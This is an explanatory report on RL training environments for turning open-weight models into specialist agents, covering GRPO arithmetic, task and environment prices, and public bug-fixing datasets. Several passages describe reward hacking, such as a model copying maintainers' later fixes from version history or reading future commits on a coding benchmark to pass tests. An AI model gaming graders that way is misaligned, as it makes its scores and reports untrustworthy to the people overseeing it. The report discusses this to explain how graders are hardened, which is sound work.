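# Are training environments the bottleneck in turning open AI models into specialist agents?

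## What a training environment is and when it limits an agent

An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 or DeepSeek's R1, is a language model that anyone can download and train further by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. On its own, the model only generates text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to something it can act on, such as a code repository, a web browser or an accounting system, and lets it take many steps towards a goal. A specialist agent does this reliably in one field.

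To get that reliability, developers usually train the model further on the kind of work they want it to do. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts take place in a software world called the training environment. Several researchers and companies believe that these environments, more than computing power or models, now limit who can build good agents. The claim matters most for people who start from an open model, since they get the weights for free but have to find everything else.

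### From weights to an agent

The harness is the program that links a model to its surroundings. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory and control logic as its parts. The harness runs in a loop, in which it sends the model the instruction and the history so far, finds the command in the reply, runs it and adds the output to the history.

The environment is what the agent's commands act on. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its possible states, the actions the agent can take, and the rule for how each action changes the state. A task adds a goal, mainly through a scoring rule, a starting state and an end point for the attempt. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the scoring as part of the environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers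 from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research institute Epoch AI, found the boundary between environment and task fuzzy in practice. The narrower definition is more useful for asking what is scarce, because adding a task to an existing environment is usually much less work than building a new environment.

In an invented example, a small library for handling dates gives the wrong weekday after 29 February, and the task is to fix it. The environment is a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system, that holds the library's code from before its maintainers fixed the bug. The actions are shell commands and file edits. The grader, which scores the attempt, is a test suite that the model cannot see. One test fails because of the bug and must pass after the repair, and the forty others, which already pass, must still pass.

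The harness gives the model the instruction. The model lists the files, opens the most likely one, runs the library on a few dates to reproduce the fault, edits a line, checks again, and ends the attempt after perhaps twenty steps. The grader then copies the hidden tests into the container, runs them, and records 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This complete attempt is called a rollout. The container is then reset and the model tries again. The second rollout differs from the first because a language model picks its words partly at random. If two of eight rollouts pass, the model's pass rate on this task is 25%.

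Next comes the weight update. A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares rollouts of the same task with one another. Each rollout gets an "advantage", which is its score r minus the group's mean μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

With two passes in eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every word of the passing rollouts slightly more probable and every word of the failing ones slightly less. This is crude because, as *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, all the words in a rollout share one advantage. If the agent opened six irrelevant files in a passing rollout before fixing the bug, the update reinforces that detour along with the fix. Over thousands of tasks, the updates still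 produce a model that repairs bugs more often.

The developer could also use the date library without RL, through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the two passing rollouts. A single good rollout is enough for this, whereas RL needs several with different outcomes. Fine-tuning therefore suits work where, as Barber and Denain put it, good attempts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get. One founder told them that trailing labs lean towards fine-tuning because large RL pipelines are difficult to run. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports gains for three models from fine-tuning on rollouts recorded in its environments. When the rollouts come from another model, usually a stronger one, this is called distillation.

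These methods need the environment to very different degrees. RL needs it throughout training, because the rollouts have to come from the model's current weights and each needs a score. Supervised fine-tuning needs it once, to produce the records, and needs the grader only to discard failures. With distillation, whoever runs the stronger model can produce and filter the records, so the developer of the weaker one trains on a file of transcripts and may never run the environment. The drawback of a fixed file, according to Li and colleagues, is that its difficulty doesn't change as the model learns. Material that is too hard can make training unstable, and material that has become easy stops helping. Still, a shortage of environments should hurt RL most, and a developer who can get good transcripts can partly avoid the problem.

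### Why identical scores leave nothing to learn

If all eight rollouts on the date library fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change. The same happens if all eight pass. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general result that GRPO can learn only from tasks on which some rollouts succeed and others fail.

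How often that happens depends on the pass rate. If rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Luo, Liu and colleagues give the sum of the two as the chance of a useless group. The chance of a mixed one is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With G = 64 and a pass rate of 2%, 0.02^64 is negligible and 0.98^64 is about 0.27, so about 73% of groups are mixed. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 0.999^64 is about 0.94, so about 6% of groups are mixed. The model therefore has to produce around 88 rollouts for each usable group in the first case and around 1,030 in the second. On a long-horizon task, one that takes many dependent steps, each rollout takes a lot of compute.

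This arithmetic fits a rule of thumb among people who build and buy tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task might be dropped once the model passes it around 70% of the time. The formula does not require dropping it, since at 70% practically every group of 64 still contains both passes and failures, but the signal weakens as the pass rate moves away from the middle. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, for a simplified version of GRPO with pass-or-fail scores, the update is largest at a pass rate of 50%.

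The evidence that dead groups significantly harm training is weaker than one might expect. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every rollout failed and found a correlation of −0.86 with the model's relative performance. But a worse model fails more problems regardless of the algorithm, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether dead groups cause worse performance or result from it.

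*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several workarounds. DAPO finds groups with identical scores and resamples, another method predicts which tasks will be useless and skips them, and a third builds a signal from the model's own uncertainty about each word. Skipping a hard task saves compute but teaches the model nothing about that task. *TRCA* (2026) instead scores the individual steps, so a failed repair that found the faulty function could rank above one that never opened the right file. This recovers information but requires a more elaborate grader.

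How useful an environment is therefore depends on the model that a developer puts into it. For example, Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a walk-through for beginners, uses a task in which a model must keep a list of names in alphabetical order over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.982 out of 1, which leaves it almost nothing to learn. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model, averaged 0.403, and after about eight hours of GRPO on two graphics cards it reached 0.578. The individual scores varied a lot, but a larger re-test confirmed the improvement.

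An environment can also lose its value during a single training run. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sorting and multiplication problems. When they fixed the difficulty at a low level, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stalled. When they fixed a very wide range of difficulty, learning continued but slowly, because few problems were at a suitable level. Raising the difficulty each time the model got 90% right at the current level worked better. *EnvHarness* (2026) reports a similar result for coding. With equal numbers of environments, those aimed at the limits of the model's ability helped more than those added without regard to it. However, this gain came through written "skills" that the model looked up, with no change to its weights.

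### What a usable environment needs

To train an agent on a repository with a bug in it, a developer must be able to reset the repository and run many copies of it at once. Attempts to fix the bug are comparable only if each starts from the same files. A live customer database is harder to use for training because it can't be reset on request. Many copies are needed because a single update may draw on hundreds of rollouts. *EnvSched* (2026) notes that training pools have grown from tens to thousands of environments, and that the cost of generating and checking rollouts has grown with them.

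The tasks need to span a range of difficulty, so that harder ones become learnable as the model masters the easier ones. One person Barber and Denain consulted suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Tasks with a 0% pass rate are risky because they may be impossible, so the usual check is to have a person solve them blind.

Above all, the scores have to be sound. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In the date library, a model might search the version history for the maintainers' later fix and copy it. Barber and Denain cite a case of a model looking at future commits on a coding benchmark. RL makes this worse because the update reinforces whatever scored well. If one rollout in 64 passes and it passes by a trick, its advantage is about +7.9, and the trick becomes more common. Interviewees named resistance to hacking as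 the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that getting there takes "many many iterations". Graders can also fail a correct repair, so public tasks need validation before anyone trains on them. Even a repair that passes without a trick may be poor engineering, since many different repairs will satisfy the same tests.

### Where the bottleneck claim comes from

The idea is older than today's agents. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, argued that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) might depend on training environments that reward general skill, and that such environments could be rare. Chess, Go and StarCraft had each produced programs that were good at one game. A commenter on the piece replied that nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a simulator, and that researchers still had plenty of unsolved environments. Ngo conceded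 that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades, and proposed testing it by asking whether people given algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the compute would know what to apply them to.

By 2025 the argument had shifted to the supply of environments. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that environments are the next frontier and credits the most direct statement of this view to the reinforcement-learning (RL) researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote in 2025 of an "era of experience". In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate the shortfall. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems, which at five minutes each would take a person about six years of continuous work. They estimate that a leading lab that spent as much compute on RL as on a model's initial training would need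 tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of human work. They assume that labs would repeat each task about as often as DeepSeek did, but admit this is uncertain. Their estimate is also for a general-purpose model at the largest scale, and a firm that wants an agent for insurance claims presumably needs much less.

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up that rents out computing power and runs a public platform for sharing environments, applied the claim to open models. Its launch post for the platform, *Environments Hub* (2025), warned that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed, and The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* reported that the company considers environments a critical bottleneck. But the same post names the infrastructure and cost of training and serving large models as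 the biggest obstacle. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities, based on interviews with people, many of whom build them for a living. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's company, Mechanize, also builds environments. Much of the testimony therefore comes from sellers, though that does not make any of them wrong.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the best-known sceptical reply, disputes the narrower claim that better environments will soon push AI progress above its existing trend. It argues that labs have been improving their environments all along, so the trend already includes the effect. It still predicts that environment quality will be "a big deal".

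### What it would take for environments to bind

Economists have a stricter term for a bottleneck, the "binding constraint". Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, looked for the binding constraints on a country's growth. Rodrik explains in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that some constraints bind more than others, so sensible policy starts by finding the most serious. For agents, an input is the binding constraint if more of it alone would raise performance while more of the other inputs alone would add little. The inputs are environments (with their tasks and graders), compute, the base model and skilled staff. The binding constraint can differ between developers and change from year to year for the same developer.

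The cleanest evidence on environments comes from Zeng and colleagues, who compared two ways of continuing to train ProRL-1.5B-v2. This small open model had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour) on some 136,000 problems. Training it on 400 new environments raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while more training on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600. This result fits the definition of environments limiting an agent. However, the model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the environments pose self-contained puzzles with no tools to operate. The new problems also adapted to the model's level, so the comparison can't separate the effect of novelty from that of better-chosen difficulty.

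*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about agents. It varies the number of environments, tasks and rollouts per task separately, and measures how fast the loss (the negative logarithm of the success rate) falls with each. The loss fell fastest with the number of distinct worlds, such as repositories or apps new to the model. By the fitted exponents, doubling the number of worlds shrinks the part of the loss that depends on worlds by about 26%, while doubling the rollouts per task shrinks the part that depends on rollouts by about 7%. In software engineering, spreading 64 environments over eight repositories instead of one raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1% with the same compute. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. These results come from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and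 it is unknown whether they hold for the largest open models.

Compute is the limit when a developer has plenty of tasks with mixed results and performance still improves with longer runs or more rollouts. There is a hint of this in the same experiments, where three quite different ways of dividing the smallest budgets ended within about a point of each other. The gap between the best and the worst reached 8 points only at 32 times the base budget. A developer with very little compute apparently gains little from choosing environments more cleverly.

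The base model is probably the limit if it never succeeds at tasks that people can do and that a stronger model sometimes completes in the same harness. No success in 1,000 rollouts suggests a pass rate below about 0.3%, which gives GRPO very little training signal. Even then, the developer should try easier tasks of the same kind before concluding that the model is the limit, because an environment without them can produce the same failures as a weak model.

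Staff are the limiting factor when extra money produces more tasks but no more sound ones. Barber and Denain heard roughly this. One founder said that finding experts is not that hard but managing them and controlling quality is, and called keeping up quality at scale the number one bottleneck. If that is right, part of the reported shortage of environments is a shortage of people who can supervise the work of building them.

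One complication for all of these tests is that a developer who divides a budget perfectly has no single binding constraint, because the last dollar buys the same improvement wherever it goes. He and colleagues derive their recommended budget from this condition. One input can bind only when something keeps the developer away from that balance, such as a supplier who refuses to sell or a misjudgement about where to spend. He and colleagues also estimate that new worlds are the best purchase only up to about 40 dollars each, and a repository with a working harness and grader plausibly costs more.

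## What AI companies pay for environments and tasks

Most environments are sold under private contracts, and nobody publishes a price list. The best public evidence is an interview study that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They held calls with nine people, got written answers from nine more, and asked another four whether the results were plausible. Some of the 18 respondents worked at "neolabs", younger model developers such as Cursor. All are anonymous, and some of the prices rest on what one or two people remembered, so the figures are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as averages.

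### The going rates

Several interviewees agreed a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. One founder thought a task could cost $20,000 but that this was rare, and prices that high come up for especially complex software engineering tasks.

The environment that the tasks run in costs extra. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a website replica, known in the trade as a "UI gym", at about $20,000. A typical one copies the pages of a food delivery site so that a model can practise ordering from it. OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which implies a bill of at least several million dollars, though a lab can reuse a replica for later models without paying again. A faithful copy of a complicated product costs much more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for something like Slack, the workplace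 messaging program.

Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A neolab researcher had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000, and one founder said seven figures or more was common. Two founders independently said an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. This premium probably reflects how few large buyers there are, since a vendor that could sell an environment to four or five labs loses the other sales by promising it to one.

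Newer prices are harder to interpret. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (May 2026) mentions Anthropic or OpenAI spending more than $10 million on single environments. This is hearsay, and it does not necessarily contradict the lower figures, because some people in the trade use "environment" for one container with one task and others use it for a whole collection of containers. At $2,000 each, $10 million would buy 5,000 tasks.

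Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November report on Chinese data vendors, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($140 to $430, at roughly seven yuan to the dollar) for a record of real user behaviour and about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for a complete step-by-step record of office work. These records are a different product from tasks with graders, but their prices fall in much the same range as the American ones.

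### What the money pays for

According to Huxiu, vendors first base a quote on what an expert normally earns for similar work and how many hours the task will take. They may then add the cost of documenting the workflow, writing the scoring rules, building the environment and fixing errors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumes that $100 buys about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At that rate, the usual price of a task is equivalent to two to twenty hours of work, and it has to cover everyone who works on the task as well as the vendor's margin.

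The work needs at least two kinds of people: software engineers to build the environment, and people from the field in question (accountants for tax returns, doctors for medical records) to describe the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score them. These can be separate businesses. Mercor started out in recruitment and has a network of more than five million experts who write tasks and graders. Deeptune, a New York start-up, had copied hundreds of business applications in two years, and Mercor was one of its customers. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor bought the company in July 2026. When he announced the deal, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves", though the purchase gave him a commercial reason to say so.

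A simulated office also needs realistic contents. Some Chinese vendors buy the internal records of bankrupt companies. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for firms that had about 100 employees at their peak, because the emails, chats and business records of a firm that size show how it worked. The vendor then has to rebuild the links between those records, so that closing a support ticket, for example, changes what appears elsewhere in the simulated office.

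Cheaper suppliers skip this step. They deliver a fixed sequence of actions recorded by a person, and the environment may not respond if the model does anything else. These recordings are good enough for supervised fine-tuning but not for RL.

The grader can take the most work to build. A program can check invoices entered into an expenses system by comparing the amounts and dates. It is harder to check whether an agent has arranged a trip to Shanghai for a manager who has only said that they want to meet someone there next week. A "message sent" status proves little, since the message may have gone to the wrong person or lacked its attachment. Experts therefore split the job into a rubric, a list of separate conditions for the grader to check. Some tasks need 40 or 50 conditions and a few need more than 100, and the price rises with the number of conditions.

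A Scale AI researcher says in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* that the industry has no settled view on how to combine program checks, rubrics and human preferences. That presumably makes it harder to sell the same product to every customer.

Someone then has to check the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried that contractors would let a language model write the tasks for them. One lab researcher complained that most people who clone websites "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let an AI write it without much care. The Scale AI researcher said that full-time experts do better work but limit how much a vendor can produce, while a crowd of freelancers is flexible but hard to supervise.

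Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese data order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of the items were done carefully, and the rest were padding. Large buyers now test each vendor by training a model with and without its data, and permanently drop vendors whose data adds nothing. A small developer can do the same in principle, but each test requires a training run.

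Grader repair continues after delivery, because a stronger model may find a shortcut that its predecessor missed. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write that the environments Chinese vendors supply to domestic labs are unreliable. They also report, based on conversations with employees, that the labs assign too few people to finding the faults. They plan to offer fault-finding as a service, so they have an interest in reporting these problems, but their account agrees with what the American interviewees said about reward hacking.

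### A budget for 500 tasks

Suppose a company wants to train an open model to process supplier invoices in one accounting program. Barber and Denain say that a single environment of this type, in which the model operates an application, might support hundreds of tasks. The company could therefore buy one environment and 500 tasks:

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | $20,000 (simple replica) | $300,000 (faithful copy) |
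| 500 tasks | $100,000 (at $200 each) | $1,000,000 (at $2,000 each) |
| Total | $120,000 | $1,300,000 |

Tasks make up 83% of the low total and 77% of the high one. The software replica costs more than the tasks only in a small project. With 50 tasks, it would account for two thirds of a $30,000 budget. For bug-fixing tasks, the software and task costs are mostly not separate, because each task usually comes with its own repository and container.

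The biggest uncertainty in the total is whether the interviewees' price ranges refer to exclusive sales, which they did not specify. If they do not, and the company wants to keep its environment private, a premium of four to five times would bring the total to between $480,000 and $6.5 million. The company could avoid the premium by building the environment itself. It already has the software, the records and the clerks who know the work, all of which a vendor would have to find. But it would need engineers who can build a resettable copy and a sound grader, and it would have to manage the project.

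The budget also assumes that all 500 tasks are usable. Some will be faulty, and others will be too easy or too hard for the chosen model. If a third of the tasks are unusable, the company has to order 750 to get 500 usable ones. It also needs separate tasks to test the trained model on, people who can run RL, computing power, and new tasks once the model has mastered the old ones.

It is unclear whether 500 tasks are enough. In the closest public comparison, described in a September 2026 guide, Mercor further trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. By Mercor's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the model then solved 27.29% of a separate set of 480 tasks on the first attempt, up from 16.11%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 1,928 training tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9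 million. Mercor is a vendor reporting on its own product, and the trained model still failed nearly three quarters of the test tasks.

One Chinese training team told Huxiu that making a model fairly good in certain specialist fields takes far more items, between 10,000 and 100,000 good ones. Even at 1,000 yuan each, they would cost $1.4 million to $14 million.

Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the company might do better to spread its tasks across several environments, because extra tasks barely helped when there were few environments. At the lowest task price, five simple replicas with 100 tasks each would cost $200,000, while one with 500 tasks would cost $120,000. But a close copy of a single program may be worth more than variety if the agent will only ever work in that program.

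### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

The founders of Mechanize, itself a vendor, argue that buyers should pay more per task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) starts its calculation from the cost of the model's attempts. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In August 2025, xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its model Grok 4. A lab that uses its processors for training can't use them to produce tokens for sale, so the token price serves as a measure of what training costs.

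At that time, according to the three, an attempt at an advanced RL task used about 100,000 tokens. They expected this to grow fivefold within a year. With 64 attempts per task, the number they take from DeepSeek-R1's training, the cost of using a task in one training run is

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

Labs use a task in several research and production runs. With five uses, its lifetime compute cost is $2,400. With the transcripts of 2025, the lifetime cost was $480, which is why they advised against spending much less than $500 per task. They argue that buying a $100 task and then spending $2,400 of compute on it is a false economy, since a poor task makes the whole run less productive. They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

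There is no sign in the public prices that several thousand dollars is typical. Barber and Denain's range, from about five months later, only reaches $2,000, and the Chinese prices from November 2026 are no higher. Labs may pay more in contracts that nobody has described.

The argument also doesn't show that a lab should spend similar amounts on tasks and compute. If the two are complements, so that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, then spending almost nothing on tasks is a mistake. But if a well-checked $300 task teaches the model nearly as much as a $3,000 one, the lab should buy the cheaper task, however much it spends on compute.

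The case for paying to find faults is stronger. Suppose 30% of a batch of tasks are faulty and the $2,400 of compute spent on each faulty task is lost. The average loss across the batch is then 0.3 × $2,400 = $720 per task, and a check that reliably caught the faults would be worth up to $720 per task. If the model also learns to cheat from a faulty grader, the check would be worth more.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated a much lower compute cost in the sceptical Redwood Research post in September 2025. Greenblatt guessed that RL on a hard software engineering task takes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. In the comments, a user called jsd quoted this estimate and linked to the article containing Mechanize's. Greenblatt, who had not seen the article before, agreed with its direction but thought it overstated what labs would spend on the average environment within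 a year by "maybe 10x or more".

jsd then worked out where the two estimates differ. Five uses of 64 attempts make 320 rollouts, which is within Greenblatt's range. The difference is in the price of a rollout, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's calculation. Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many smaller tasks, that models don't always need long reasoning, and that the price a lab charges customers could easily be three times what the compute costs it. For the hardest software tasks alone, Greenblatt conceded, much of the gap closes.

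A reader of the version on Redwood Research's blog argued that the estimate is ten to a hundred times too low, because 100 training steps of 100 rollouts each would put the number of rollouts closer to 10,000. But a training run normally spreads its rollouts over many tasks, so the reader's figure makes sense for an environment that contains many tasks and much less sense for a single task.

All of these numbers describe labs that train the largest models. For someone who trains a small open model, environments take up a much larger share of the budget. If the model's tokens cost $1 per million, a made-up but plausible price, then 64 attempts at a task, at 500,000 tokens each, cost $32. One pass over 500 tasks would cost $16,000, and ten passes $160,000. The tasks and their environment cost at least $120,000 and may cost over $1 million. Buying cheap tasks would waste little compute, because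 the whole training run uses little.

### Total spending compared with compute

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. There is no public figure for what it actually spent. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 amount. The comparison is imperfect because it involves two different companies and the $19 billion covers much more than RL. Still, they conclude that compute costs far exceed environment costs, even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

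Other estimates support this. Interconnects had heard that total spending on environments was in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Handshake, a vendor, estimates that several leading AI companies each spend close to $1 billion a year on "human data", according to 黄 (2026), in *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？*. Human data also includes written examples and ratings of answers, so environments can only be part of that spending. Greenblatt expected labs to spend about ten times as much on RL compute as on environments and would not have been surprised by a larger gap.

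Environments could be scarce even though labs spend a small share of their budgets on them, because labs may be unable to spend more. Greenblatt doubts that labs can scale up this spending quickly and effectively, whereas they already have an industrial process for buying compute. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the founder's company from growing its revenue. If this is common, the leading labs may be short of good environments even though they have money left to buy them. The founder is a seller, but a seller's admission that it cannot meet demand is more credible than a claim that its product is important.

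The labs are trying to make environments easier to get in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer, probably to turn environments into a commodity and push down prices. OpenAI seems to use fewer vendors but spend more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to build replicas of them.

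Spending by Chinese labs matters more directly for open models, since most of the best ones come from China. Forbes reported, according to EconoTimes, that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it isn't broken down to show spending on environments. Huxiu puts China's core budget for high-end data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million, so both estimates can be right only if they cover different spending.

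Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest American vendors, sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these contributed a great deal to the open-weight models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, anyone who downloads either model gets some of the benefit of those environments for free, although the environments stay private. Researchers at the labs that Interconnects visited, however, said they found the data on offer rather poor and spent a good deal of their own time making environments.

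### How small a builder can be

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. Almost all were at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Halluminate, a San Francisco company that builds environments for financial work, had nine employees when it raised $30 million in October 2026. It had previously raised $8.5 million in total. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the company was profitable, that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers, and that annualised revenue had passed the middle of the eight-figure range. If so, that would be around $5 million per employee, though the annual figure is extrapolated from one quarter's sales.

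Halluminate's team of nine has a network of finance experts who help write its tasks. In August 2026 it released a test set of 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals. Working deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks. In one, the agent has to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%. A small team can evidently produce tasks at this level, but it needs access to people who have done the work, and they are harder to find than programmers.

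Investors have backed several companies with the same approach. Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms with code, logs, support tickets and message threads, and had raised $40 million by July 2026, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in fields such as accounting and healthcare administration. It raised $16 million in October, and says it checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, to make cheating harder. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that micro1, another training firm, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments. That would match the sum Anthropic was discussing a year earlier, and would mostly buy raw material. Machine-written environments could undercut all of these companies, but the investors are evidently betting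 that human experts will stay necessary for some time.

Environments do not stay useful for long. Wu estimates that Halluminate has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months, through longer tasks, harder reasoning or more files, to keep them useful for the leading models. Over two years, that is an increase of eight to sixteen times. There is no standard measure of complexity, and Wu clearly benefits if customers need to keep buying. But the estimate is consistent with how tasks lose value as models improve. If the hours of expert work grow even half as fast as the complexity, a private environment that costs $1 million today would cost several million to replace in two years.

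A developer with an open model can follow a slower schedule than the leading labs, because an environment that has become too easy for the labs might still suit a model some months behind. A vendor with a non-exclusive contract could resell that environment at little extra cost. Forbes describes vendors who offer standardised datasets to several buyers in this way. But Wu says Halluminate wants to work with the leading labs first, and that selling to other businesses is not a priority for now.

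## Software engineering, where public tasks became plentiful

Someone who wants to train a coding agent can mostly avoid the private market, because researchers have recently published more bug-fixing tasks than most teams could use. The field's standard test, SWE-bench Verified, has only 500 problems. According to SWE-bench, human annotators reviewed each one to check that the description was clear, the tests were correct and the problem was solvable. The problems are meant for measuring models, and a developer who trained on them could no longer trust the score.

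In December 2024, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* introduced one of the first sets meant for training, with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. The same team also released 64,689 issues (bug reports and requests) from 358 repositories, without environments to run them in. Bug descriptions were already plentiful, so the shortage was of working copies of the software with tests attached. By July 2026, a developer could get about 198,000 software tasks from one place.

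### Why code was the easy case

Programmers leave unusually complete records. Open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub keep their past versions, usually with the discussion that led to each change. A contributor proposes a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits with a description, and the maintainers review it before merging it. If the pull request fixes a bug, the version just before it can serve as a task's starting state, the bug report as the instruction and the merged edit as a known solution.

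Many pull requests also add tests. Maintainers use these tests to keep the bug from coming back, but they work equally well for grading an agent's attempt to fix it. Accountants, by contrast, rarely write a program to check their corrections to a ledger.

Resets are also easy, since a developer can start a fresh container for each rollout, but they become harder at scale. *SWE-World* (2026) points out that each repository needs its own installation procedure, and that storing and distributing the containers for a large training run takes a lot of infrastructure. One set of 32,079 tasks fills about 26 terabytes. This is inconvenient for a university group, but more funding would solve it.

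### Mining past changes

The more obvious way to get tasks is to search past pull requests for fixes that came with tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million included tests, and 806,000 of those also referred to an issue. Dropping less active repositories left 584,000 candidates in about 21,700 repositories.

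Then each repository had to be installed and run, which had previously taken people a lot of time. The team used an AI agent that reads the code, tries to install what it needs, checks the error messages and tries again. With one attempt per repository, it succeeded on only about 20% of them. In a separate trial on 103 repositories, the best version of the agent succeeded on 27% with one attempt and 63% with ten, while a fixed sequence of steps succeeded on 12% and 16% respectively. The team used one attempt to save money, so anyone willing to pay for retries could probably get many more tasks.

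The pipeline ran each project's tests before and after the maintainers' fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 41,349 tasks. Three language models judged whether the issue gave enough information to act on, and the pipeline removed tasks with unstable results across three repeat runs. The final set has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

Installation cost about $1,900 in model fees, and building the containers took about 26,400 job-hours. Even at an assumed dollar per job-hour, the two would total less than a dollar per finished task, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that vendors charge. The comparison favors the public route because it leaves out the team's salaries and because the maintainers had already done the expert work for free.

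Badertdinov and colleagues released another 120,000 tasks based on pull requests that lack an issue. A language model wrote each task description from the pull request, so the description may give away the answer. In a check of 509 of these descriptions, 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a system that also generates missing tests. One agent builds the container, another writes tests and a third writes the problem description. The third agent sees the tests, so it can mention any function names they require. To save work, the first agent builds at most ten containers per repository, and each remaining pull request uses the one closest to it in time. The team produced 100,000 Python tasks from 6 million pull requests and initially published about 20,000.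 Four doctoral students checked 100 randomly chosen tasks and found 94 valid.

A year earlier, *R2E-Gym* (2025) built tasks without using pull requests. It started from commits, the individual saved changes in a project's history, and generated the descriptions and tests. The project's page, *R2E Gym*, reports more than 8,100 problems in 13 repositories.

### Planting bugs in working code

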